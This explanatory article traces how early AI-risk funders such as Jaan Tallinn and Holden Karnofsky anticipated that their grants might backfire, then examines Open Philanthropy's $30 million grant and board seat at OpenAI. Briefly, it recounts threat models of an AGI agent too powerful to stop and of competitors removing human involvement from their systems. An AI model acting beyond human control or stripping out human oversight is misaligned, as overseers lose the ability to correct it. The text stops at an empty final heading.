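# How early funders of AI risk work feared it could backfire, and what happened

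## Who were the early funders, and which harms did they name in advance?

Around 2011, a few wealthy donors began funding research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They feared that people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and then lose control of it or put it to terrible uses. Few others funded such work at the time, so this small group strongly influenced what the field studied and how it presented itself.

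People in that circle also wrote about how the money might do harm. A grant backfires when it leaves the problem the donor wanted to reduce worse than it would have been without the grant. They discussed whether grants could speed up AI progress, create hype about AGI, discredit the cause by raising the alarm too early, lead to unwise regulation, or provoke hostility from researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, the largest early funder, wrote most of these warnings, so the fears attributed to early funders are largely his.

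### The donors and the size of their gifts

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, was one of the first funders of AI risk work. According to Coefficient Giving's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he was a major donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. He also co-founded two newer groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston.

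*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call between the two men and the weeks of emails that followed. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. He compared himself to a terminally ill man looking for a cure. He granted that it might be too early to build safety tools, but doing nothing seemed to him much worse. He also wanted many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not".

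In 2015 Elon Musk announced a larger sum, $10 million, for the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers. About 300 applicants requested roughly $100 million. Open Philanthropy also contributed to the round. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that Musk had moved his time and much of his funding to OpenAI, a new AI laboratory that was then a nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, where it was first called GiveWell Labs. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a January 2014 conversation in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked Karnofsky how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered, "Less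 than Good Ventures has", but added that he was still looking into it all. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority two years later.

The early gifts were tiny compared with the money going into the AI industry. The Singularity Institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009, and it raised $1,237,557 in 2014 after being renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked, spent about £700,000 in 2013. According to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. Grants to groups of MIRI's size could hardly have changed the pace of AI through money alone. If the early funders sped anything up, they probably did it through ideas, introductions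 and the careers they made possible, or by funding AI companies directly.

### Defusing a bomb that nobody understands

Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that supporting the Singularity Institute felt like helping to defuse a bomb. Dario Amodei, a young scientist on the call who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the analogy assumed far too much knowledge. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what people expected, and the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones "most likely to set off the bomb". Karnofsky argued more mildly that people who know nothing about bombs will not have ideas that help the bomb squad when it comes, and should spend their effort elsewhere. Neither argument persuaded Tallinn, who replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof lay on whoever claimed that the work could not be useful.

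Amodei warned of backfire but didn't explain how it might happen, and the same warning could apply to almost any action taken under deep ignorance. A year later, Karnofsky described a way it could happen.

GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In a 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the group. He questioned its competence, citing weak public arguments, few impressive endorsements, and a 2009 theft that took $118,803 of that year's small budget. He also claimed that the Institute's arguments "would, if accepted, increase rather than decrease the risk" of an AI catastrophe.

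The reasoning starts from the Institute's view of AGI, as Karnofsky understood it. In this view, an AGI will have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and will act to get the highest score it can. It will be too powerful for anyone to stop, so the outcome depends on whether people give it a "Friendly" function, one in harmony with what they want, before they switch it on. The Institute hoped to work out the theory of Friendliness and then either build such a machine itself or give the theory to others.

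Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the Institute had a formal argument that its design was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. The proof might rest on a wrong definition of safety. The programmers might have correctly captured the values they chose, but those values might have catastrophic consequences nobody foresaw. Or the machine's model of the world might contain a flaw that shows only after it has made large changes. The Institute itself said a small error in any of these would be fatal, and complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

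He then described a path he considered safer, which programmers were already following. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky called this kind of software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool shows the user the result and its reasoning, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that nearly all software so far could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI by default, and that tools would let people experiment safely before they trusted a machine to act.

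The Institute assumed that AGI would be an agent, worked on theory for building agents, and gave little thought to tools. Anyone who accepted its advice would therefore move from building tools to the more dangerous work of building agents.

Karnofsky claimed only that if the Institute's work changed the risk of extinction, it would raise it. He thought the work was far more likely to have no effect than a bad one, and he put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out meaningless or irrelevant at more than 90%. He recommended that donors withhold money from the Institute, partly because losing support might push it to improve, though he did not think it should go entirely unfunded. He said donors committed to the cause could put their money in a fund for later use. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints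 were either correct or wrong in ways the Institute had never clearly explained in writing.

In the 2011 emails, Tallinn had argued that a system that only reports its predictions is unstable, because someone needs only to attach a trivial "master" program that asks it for the best action and then performs it. If several groups owned such systems, he argued, competition would push each of them to eliminate the time its machine spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky replied in 2012 that a programmer who releases an agent to grab power is already ignoring ordinary caution and would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either. He said the world needs security measures against such people. That seems right about reckless programmers, but the competitive pressure Tallinn described would presumably affect every group in the race, including any that would rather be careful.

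Yudkowsky gave a second answer in the dispute about tools and agents in October 2013, when Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, met MIRI to argue about its strategy. In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), he conceded that a question-answering system without goals might be possible, but objected that it would take "an additional 50 years of development" beyond what a Friendly AI would need. Amodei said that this was new to him. He had thought that Yudkowsky considered such a system unsafe or incoherent, and now understood the only problem to be that others would build a dangerous machine sooner.

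In 2012, Karnofsky warned about one group's ideas, and a funder who believed him could choose other grantees. He later warned about publicity, which is harder to avoid because almost any grant in a neglected field draws some attention to the field.

### The warnings of 2015 and 2016

In the 2015 report, Open Philanthropy's staff asked whether supporting the field could lead to unwarranted or premature regulation, and guessed that their funding would probably make such regulation less likely. They also named the risk that early work would prove redundant, because they thought the largest dangers were probably at least a couple of decades away and people working closer to that time might do all the important work.

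Karnofsky gave a fuller statement in 2016, when he explained why AI risk would receive more senior staff time than any other cause. He based the decision on the prospect of "transformative AI", his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years. He was moderately confident in that estimate, and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

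In a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the previous year's report, Karnofsky wrote, "I think it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good," and he had particular chains of events in mind.

In one feared scenario, a funder or its grantees publicize AI risk, and journalists turn the message into crude or inaccurate stories. The stories make it more likely that governments regulate too early or in the wrong way, and researchers who oppose such regulation then become hostile to any talk of risk. Karnofsky believed that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed "to some degree" to bad coverage.

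Early funding could also do harm through the research it supports. If a funder promotes lines of work without enough input from leading AI scientists, the work may be poor, and people may come to take the whole subject less seriously, including better work that comes later.

He also worried that people Open Philanthropy paid to think about misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw as much attention as possible to their topic, which could again lead to early regulation. He thought regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or harmful, since it might slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad.

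At the end of the post Karnofsky gathered his main "risks and reservations" into one list of six:

1. The forecast might be wrong. He had thought hard about the 10% figure and had strong technical advisers, but his information was limited and he could not share all of it.
2. Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its view of the cause. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.)
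3. Its work might add to inaccurate media portrayals of AI risk and so lead to premature or counterproductive regulation, "among other problems".
4. The cause might not be neglected after all. Well-funded laboratories and famous people had taken an interest, and they might cover everything that needed doing.
5. It might be futile to predict, plan for or work on dangers so distant and so poorly understood.
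6. Catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work would look like a poor use of resources.

Only the third item describes a backfire in the strict sense. Items 1, 4, 5 and 6 would waste money and time that could have gone to the donor's other causes, but they would not make AI more dangerous. The echo chamber is a source of error that could lead to waste or harm, depending on the error. Karnofsky had reason to mention it, since the three advisers he relied on most for his forecast were Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, whom he described in the companion post as close friends, relatively junior, and not a representative sample of researchers. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it, was a research analyst at GiveWell by 2015.

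Karnofsky promised precautions against these dangers, mainly consulting widely with AI researchers before any major grant. He also thought a philanthropist in his position should take large risks, and that this one was worth taking.

### The harm that the list left out

In the main text of the 2016 post, Karnofsky did not name faster AI progress as a harm that his own grants might cause. The omission is conspicuous given the later argument over OpenAI and Anthropic, but his views at the time gave him little reason to count a modest acceleration as a harm. He expected further progress in AI to be good on the whole, with benefits for medical diagnosis, road safety, translation, education, science and energy. One of his objections to early regulation was that it would slow this progress.

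He did see a danger that if AI capabilities (what the systems can do, as distinct from how safe they are) improved quickly and unexpectedly, society would have less time to adapt, and institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might skimp on precautions. But he did not connect these risks with the plans he set out a few pages later, although two of them could have contributed in obvious ways. He hoped to fund fellowships that would increase the number of people with deep technical knowledge of AI, and work on the reliability and usability of machine learning. A critic could have asked where the fellows would find jobs, and who else would want more usable machine learning.

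By then, people were already worried about the speed of AI progress. The worry drew on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which holds that a society should try to slow dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones, so the order in which inventions arrive matters more than the overall pace. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Differential progress*, a short reading guide, cites a section of his 2002 article "Existential Risks" as an early discussion. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made speed a more serious concern. As Coefficient Giving summarised it in 2015, he argued that AI could go from human-level to much more intelligent very quickly, and that this could leave the world with an extremely powerful agent whose aims conflict with ours. If so, people would have to do most of the safety work before that transition, and every year of delay would be valuable.

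The fear that AI risk work could backfire appears only partly in the early conversations with Tallinn and MIRI. Tallinn's 2011 remark about rival owners of AGI concerned competition at the final stage of AI development. In its summary of the October 2013 meeting, MIRI (2014) listed twelve disagreements among the participants. Yudkowsky said there that development might be faster and harder to control than anyone would like, but none of the twelve disagreements was about whether safety work could itself speed up AI.

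The clearest early version comes from the January 2014 conversation, in which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that faster economic growth, though normally good, might be bad for the world in the long run. They argued that work on capabilities "parallelizes more easily" than work on safety, because it can be divided among many researchers and sources of funding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years, which any number of people can share, while making it safe takes 30 years of consecutive thought that extra staff cannot shorten. With 20 capabilities researchers, AGI arrives after 50 years, and the safety work is finished in time. If a richer world hires 50, AGI arrives after 20 years, ten years before the safety work is finished.

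MIRI's two representatives were much less sure of this view, and even of the direction of the effect, than of their other claims about AI. Karnofsky replied with the good point that wealth also makes a society better at noticing and handling strange emergencies. He gave MIRI as an example, since he doubted that an organisation like it could have existed in a poorer world.

The argument was about growth, and it applies as much to a malaria charity as to an AI safety grant. It becomes a warning about AI risk funding only with the added claim that such funding draws money, talent or interest into AI generally, where capabilities research can absorb them more readily than safety research. The published summary of the conversation does not include that claim.

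Karnofsky had come close to raising this concern in 2012. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel, the technology investor, as an impressive supporter of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky noticed that Thiel seemed to want innovation in general to go faster, which seemed at odds with the Institute's view that AGI would be catastrophic by default. He suggested that Thiel might be supporting the Institute "to increase general interest in ambitious technology". If that guess was right, at least one donor valued an AI risk group as a way to promote technology. But Karnofsky used the point only to discount Thiel's endorsement, and did not ask whether the Institute's work was in fact increasing interest in technology.

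In September 2015, Open Philanthropy published *Differential Technological Development* (Beckstead 2015), which set out the assumptions behind its grants for science and for global catastrophic risks. The staff had been considering which areas of research it would be good to speed up and which "might create additional risks if accelerated". Beckstead presumed by default that economic and technological development is positive, but stressed how poorly anyone can predict its effects. The post included AI as one of its cases. A LessWrong notice, *Differential Technology Development*, recommended the post for its simple model, which weighs the good a friendly AI would do against the harm from an unfriendly one. Readers can enter their own assumptions to see whether speeding up AI would be worthwhile.

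Open Philanthropy had already identified the question, and had a way to calculate an answer, the year before Karnofsky drew up his list. The most likely explanation for the omission is that it applied the question to a different part of its work. Beckstead expected the answers to guide its choice of scientific research and only "to a lesser extent" its work on catastrophic risks. Grants in biology or computing are meant to speed up research, so their funders ask what they are speeding up, while a funder of safety research can easily assume that its grants advance only safety.

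At this stage, even the people who most feared fast AI development did not blame safety funding for it. Tomasik (2015), in *Differential intellectual progress as a positive-sum project*, warned that fast development could produce extremely powerful AI before society had worked out how to use it well. He wanted to ease the arms race among developers so that they would take fewer risks and have more time to plan. He also named MIRI's research as one important way to tackle the problem, so in his account the money that went to MIRI was part of the remedy.

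The table lists the harms by the year of the earliest warning listed for each. It includes the warnings about speed that nobody had yet directed at the funders' own grants.

| Harm | Mechanism | Who named it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meant action sets off the danger | Nobody understands the danger well enough to know which steps are safe | Amodei, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | 2011 |
| Owners of AGI cut back human involvement | Rivals compete to have the most powerful system running without pause | Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn | 2011 |
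| Developers choose a more dangerous design | They accept the Singularity Institute's assumption that AGI must be an agent | Karnofsky | 2012 |
| Capabilities outrun safety | Economic growth helps capabilities research more, because more people can share it | Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, in MIRI | 2014 |
| Premature regulation | Funding draws attention to the risks | Coefficient Giving; Karnofsky | 2015; 2016 |
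| Wasted effort | Others do the work later, or the problem proves easy or hopeless | Coefficient Giving; Karnofsky | 2015; 2016 |
| Science funding speeds up a dangerous field | Some technologies add risk if they arrive early | Beckstead | 2015 |
| Powerful AI arrives before society is ready | Fast development and an arms race leave little time to plan | Tomasik | 2015 |
| Inaccurate media coverage | Campaigns raise the profile of AI risk and journalists exaggerate it | Karnofsky | 2016 |
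| Hostile AI researchers | They oppose regulation and blame those who talk about risk | Karnofsky | 2016 |
| A discredited field | Funders promote research without the support of leading scientists | Karnofsky | 2016 |
| Distorted judgement | Friends and allies reinforce the funder's views | Karnofsky | 2016 |

### Four questions to ask of each fear

A fear from 2012 or 2016 may match an event of the following decade, such as regulation or faster AI progress, even if the funding didn't cause that event. A fair test of whether the funding backfired therefore has to take four questions in turn, and the claim that it did can fail at any of them.

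Some of the fears are so vague that almost any outcome would seem to confirm them, which makes it hard to tell whether the harm occurred. "Premature" regulation, for instance, means regulation that comes before people understand the risk, so two people who disagree about the risk will disagree about whether a given law was early or late.

Funders may have contributed to the harms they feared through their grants, their investments, or their ideas. A grant pays for work that someone can usually trace. An investment gives a company capital and the investor a stake in its success. A published idea can influence people the funder never met and would never have chosen to support. An early donor to MIRI might bear very little responsibility through grants or investments, but a good deal through the spread of ideas.

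The hardest question is what would have happened without the early funders, and Karnofsky has since answered one form of it bluntly. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if everyone worried about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would eagerly fill the gap. He may well be right, though he is judging a world that his own grants helped to shape. His answer also concerns people leaving a large and rich industry, so it does not settle what difference the same people made by entering when the field was small and one laboratory more or less might have mattered a great deal. A more sweeping version of the argument holds that any feasible technology will arrive sooner or later, whatever a funder does. *Differential technological development*, an entry on the Effective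 Altruism Forum, records that Bostrom considered this argument and rejected it. On his own principle, the order and timing of inventions can matter even if all of them eventually arrive.

Whether the benefits outweighed the harm depends on values and forecasts as well as facts. Suppose a grant brought powerful AI forward by a year and also trained fifty good safety researchers. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that further progress was mostly beneficial, so he might have counted the earlier arrival as a second benefit. Tallinn put the chance of disaster in double digits, and Yudkowsky expected catastrophe if AI smarter than people came before the theory to make it safe. For either of them, the lost year could outweigh the benefit of the added researchers.

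## Did the $30 million grant to OpenAI and its board seat backfire?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI later became one of the leading AI companies, so this grant is the obvious candidate if any single grant by an early funder sped up the technology the funder feared. It is also unusually easy to study, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons, OpenAI's nonprofit filed tax returns, and several former directors have since testified in court.

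The grant probably made little difference to the pace of AI, although it was a larger part of OpenAI's early income than most people realised in 2017. The board seat gave people worried about AI risk a vote for several years, until they lost a fight over the chief executive. The hardest harm to rule out is from the endorsement that came with the grant.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy (2017) offered it $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it wished. Karnofsky would join the board, visit the office about once a week, and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance work.

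Open Philanthropy was open about wanting influence more than research. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a few laboratories that employed top researchers and were trying to build it would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. These laboratories could give safety researchers a good place to work, make safety research respectable, and eventually help shape policy. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also found planning ten years ahead very hard, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help it respond to whatever happened.

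Inside OpenAI, Karnofsky planned to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for serious analysis of future policy problems. He also planned to encourage "high-quality basic research". That aim is in tension with any fear of fast progress, since basic research at an AI laboratory can advance capabilities as easily as safety.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat instead. A grant for safety research alone would have been easier to defend against the charge of speeding up AI, although OpenAI could then have shifted some of its own money from safety to capabilities. The narrower grant would probably not have come with a board seat.

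Open Philanthropy did not explain how the grant might speed up AI. Yet it acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into "advancing the state of the art", and it expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", even without the partnership. Together, these statements imply that it saw more money for OpenAI's AI research as a good thing, which fits Karnofsky's 2016 view that AI progress would mostly benefit the world. Open Philanthropy may have weighed the danger in private, since it consulted safety groups and other laboratories before deciding and said that it could not easily communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant. But readers in 2017 could not tell from its public case whether anyone had tried to estimate how much the grant would speed up AI.

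Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also had close ties. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the end of its write-up, which OpenAI staff had reviewed before publication.

Disclosure did not solve the problem, because Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which labs mattered most, and at least two of them worked at one of the labs it named. Karnofsky had listed an echo chamber among his main worries only a year earlier. Still, the advisers were right that OpenAI was important, and a more independent panel of experts might well have missed that.

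### How much could the money have sped up AI?

The grant can be compared with what OpenAI's nonprofit spent and received, using the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. It can also be compared with Microsoft's investment, which was $1 billion in 2019, according to AI Law Wiki. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that one of Musk's lawyers said in court that Microsoft had invested a total of $13 billion by 2023.

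| Part of the grant | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One year, $10 million | The nonprofit's spending in 2017, $28.7 million | 35% |
| One year, $10 million | The nonprofit's spending in 2018, $51.5 million | 19% |
| Whole grant, $30 million | All donations to the nonprofit, 2016 to 2019, $130.5 million | 23% |
| One year, $10 million | Microsoft's investment in 2019, $1 billion | 1% |
| Whole grant, $30 million | Microsoft's investment in 2019, $1 billion | 3% |
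| Whole grant, $30 million | Microsoft's investments from 2019 to 2023, $13 billion | 0.2% |

Ten million dollars would have covered about a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017, or roughly two-thirds of its payroll. If nobody had replaced the money, OpenAI would have had to hire fewer people or run fewer experiments. So the claim that the grant was too small to matter is wrong for OpenAI's early years.

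Open Philanthropy was among OpenAI's main early donors, measured by its share of all donations. Musk gave $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on his later lawsuit, so together they supplied about half of what the nonprofit received through 2019. Later donations were small, and including those through 2024 lowers Open Philanthropy's share only to 22%.

People in 2017 had a different impression, because OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman reported that some people called the seat surprisingly cheap at 3% of the eventual endowment. A commenter on the post pointed out that a pledge is not the same as money received. By the end of 2019, donors had given the nonprofit only about 13% of the pledged sum.

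Microsoft's first payment to OpenAI was 33 times the size of the grant, so OpenAI built its systems of the 2020s mostly with money from other sources. The grant could have contributed to those systems mainly by helping OpenAI become strong enough by 2019 to attract an investor like Microsoft.

At the rate OpenAI spent in 2018, $30 million would last about seven months. As a crude estimate, then, the grant put OpenAI about seven months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, assuming that research advanced in proportion to spending and that no one else would have provided the money. The effect on AI as a whole would be smaller, because other laboratories did not receive the grant, though OpenAI's success might have pushed them to move faster.

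The grant may have come when OpenAI especially needed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during talks about OpenAI's future. That was twice the rate of Open Philanthropy's grant. *Schedule O*, an attachment to OpenAI's 2018 tax return, reports that an unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017 but paid it only in 2018. The sum matches both the last two years of the Open Philanthropy grant and one year of Musk's donations. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, its money covered 39% of OpenAI's spending in 2018, the year Musk left the board.

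The nonprofit ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million. By then, OpenAI should have received two years of Open Philanthropy's money. Without that money, it would have owed about $18 million more than it owned, unless it had spent less or found the money elsewhere.

Without the grant, OpenAI probably would have found the money elsewhere. It had well-known founders and had started work more than a year before the grant. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes how the founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary in 2017, because they wanted enough money to compete with Google and other companies. With less money, they would most likely have created the subsidiary and looked for investors sooner. Other early backers might also have paid more of what they had pledged.

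No public evidence shows that OpenAI would have delayed or hurried its plans over a grant of this size. A supporter of the grant can still argue that it may have slowed AI down by letting OpenAI turn to investors later, and so delaying when it had a billion dollars to spend on computers.

Critics of the grant can reply that research depends on luck, and that money buys more attempts. If each serious experiment cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of giving a result that would win over a large investor, a laboratory with $100 million would have a 63% chance of at least one such result, and a laboratory with $70 million would have a 51% chance. On these made-up figures, the $30 million grant raised OpenAI's odds of a breakthrough by about 13 percentage points. If OpenAI could have drawn on the whole $1 billion pledge, the grant would have barely changed the odds.

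The argument holds only if a laboratory without a spectacular result cannot raise money, but young technology companies often raise it on a good story and modest progress. OpenAI could have accepted a smaller sum on worse terms and carried on. The grant could still have saved OpenAI some months and spared it a weaker bargaining position, so it probably had some effect. It seems unlikely to have sped up or slowed the field by more than a few months, and it is unclear which it did.

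After 2019, the nonprofit's filings are little help in measuring the laboratory. OpenAI told the tax authorities that it had created a new company that year to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". The nonprofit's spending then fell from $51 million to $3.3 million in a single year because the company had taken over most of the work (Fortune, 2026). Open Philanthropy lost any influence the grant had given it over OpenAI's budget, and its remaining influence depended on the board.

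### The board seat, from Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky was an unpaid director from 2017 to 2021, according to the filings. He was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first $1 billion, probably the most important decisions of his term. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of the new company, and a director worried about safety would have had good reason to insist on that. But there is no public record of what Karnofsky argued for or how he voted.

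Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. But the grant, which had promised Open Philanthropy one director, had already run its three years, so Toner is better described as someone who shared many of the funder's concerns than as its representative.

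By 2022 she was one of nine directors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in November 2018, was another. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley remembered being "cautiously optimistic" when she joined.

In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's leading scientist, helped to remove him. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 lists Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, as a chief executive who earned $3,720.

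Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft if the board did not bring Altman back. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Of the nine directors who served in 2022, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were on the board in 2024. Open Philanthropy had largely lost whatever influence it bought in 2017, either directly or through people who shared its views.

The board seat carried more than symbolic influence, even though the directors used their greatest power and failed. They removed Altman as chief executive for a few days, and he might well have stayed out if the staff or the investors had reacted differently. A funder willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact", as Open Philanthropy had put it, could regard that as the sort of chance it had paid for. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they failed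 partly because they had not secured the support of the employees or Microsoft beforehand. The company needed its staff and Microsoft's computers to keep working.

Critics who stress that OpenAI needed the $30 million in 2017 weaken their own case, because that need makes it easier to believe that the funder had real influence then. But if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, as a defender might say, the defender has to explain why its leaders would have listened to the donor. By 2023 Microsoft had invested more than 400 times as much as Open Philanthropy gave, and a director's vote was the only source of influence left from 2017 that did not shrink with the donor's share of the money.

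### What the lawsuit and the restructuring revealed

Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave $38 million. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. It did not concern Open Philanthropy's grant, but several participants testified about the same years.

Fortune (2026) reported that jurors heard from Toner and McCauley about the decision to fire Altman. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. Altman called himself honest, criticised how the board had handled his removal, and blamed "misunderstandings". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about what OpenAI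 owed Musk, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

Karnofsky took a single seat on the nonprofit's board in 2017. That year, the founders discussed a for-profit company in which Musk could have named four of twelve directors, while Altman, Sutskever and the co-founder Greg Brockman would each have had one seat. The plan failed, but it shows that the founders' ambitions already went well beyond a research charity. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy described OpenAI simply as a nonprofit and did not discuss how it would keep its influence if OpenAI's structure changed.

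Musk's experience also suggests that Open Philanthropy could have done worse. He acknowledged in court that no contract governed his donation and said he had relied on OpenAI's mission and charter, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. Open Philanthropy at least announced a specific role for itself, and Karnofsky stayed on the board for about three years after Musk left, but neither donor kept a lasting say in what the company did.

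OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission and other people's interests as well as profit. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what donors had given by 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation holds 26% of the company, appoints all of its directors and can replace them at any time.

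On paper, the nonprofit still has the kind of power that its directors used against Altman. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, which OpenAI disputes. The events of 2023 are a good reason to doubt that the legal right to dismiss directors is enough when staff and investors oppose the people using it.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano, whose ties to Karnofsky had appeared in the 2017 disclosures, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation announced that he would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board. There is no evidence that the grant led to his appointment, but his decision to join shows that at least one person from that circle still thinks a role inside OpenAI can reduce the danger, even after the defeat of 2023.

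### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's actions or its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any of these reviews, though it never promised to. According to its filings, the nonprofit received $2.7 million in donations in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021, so Open Philanthropy cannot have renewed the grant at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy could have stopped simply because OpenAI had a rich corporate investor by then, without having judged the grant a failure.

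There is little evidence that the partnership changed OpenAI. Supporters of the grant say it brought improvements that no one can describe because of confidentiality, and that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. This is plausible, since directors seldom discuss board business in public, but outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI did employ people who worked on safety, including Amodei, its research director by 2018. But he and Christiano were there before Karnofsky joined the board, so their work is poor evidence of what the seat achieved.

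Toner's testimony suggests a small improvement under a later board. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial as a journalist, reports that Toner said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This doesn't establish who deserves credit for the improvement.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy predicted that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if powerful AI came early. That forecast has held up well. OpenAI remains one of the few companies at the front of the field, and KTVU reported during the trial that it was valued at $852 billion. Its success also raised the stakes of the grant, because a mistake about OpenAI would now involve one of the most influential companies in the world.

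The funder's agreement with OpenAI's leaders seems to have held up much worse. In 2017 it called them "highly value-aligned" and said it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, although it would not be surprised if some emerged. Six years later a former Open Philanthropy employee helped remove OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now also works, according to Wiblin. People change employers for many reasons, but this group seems very unlikely to describe OpenAI's leaders the same way today.

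### The price of an endorsement

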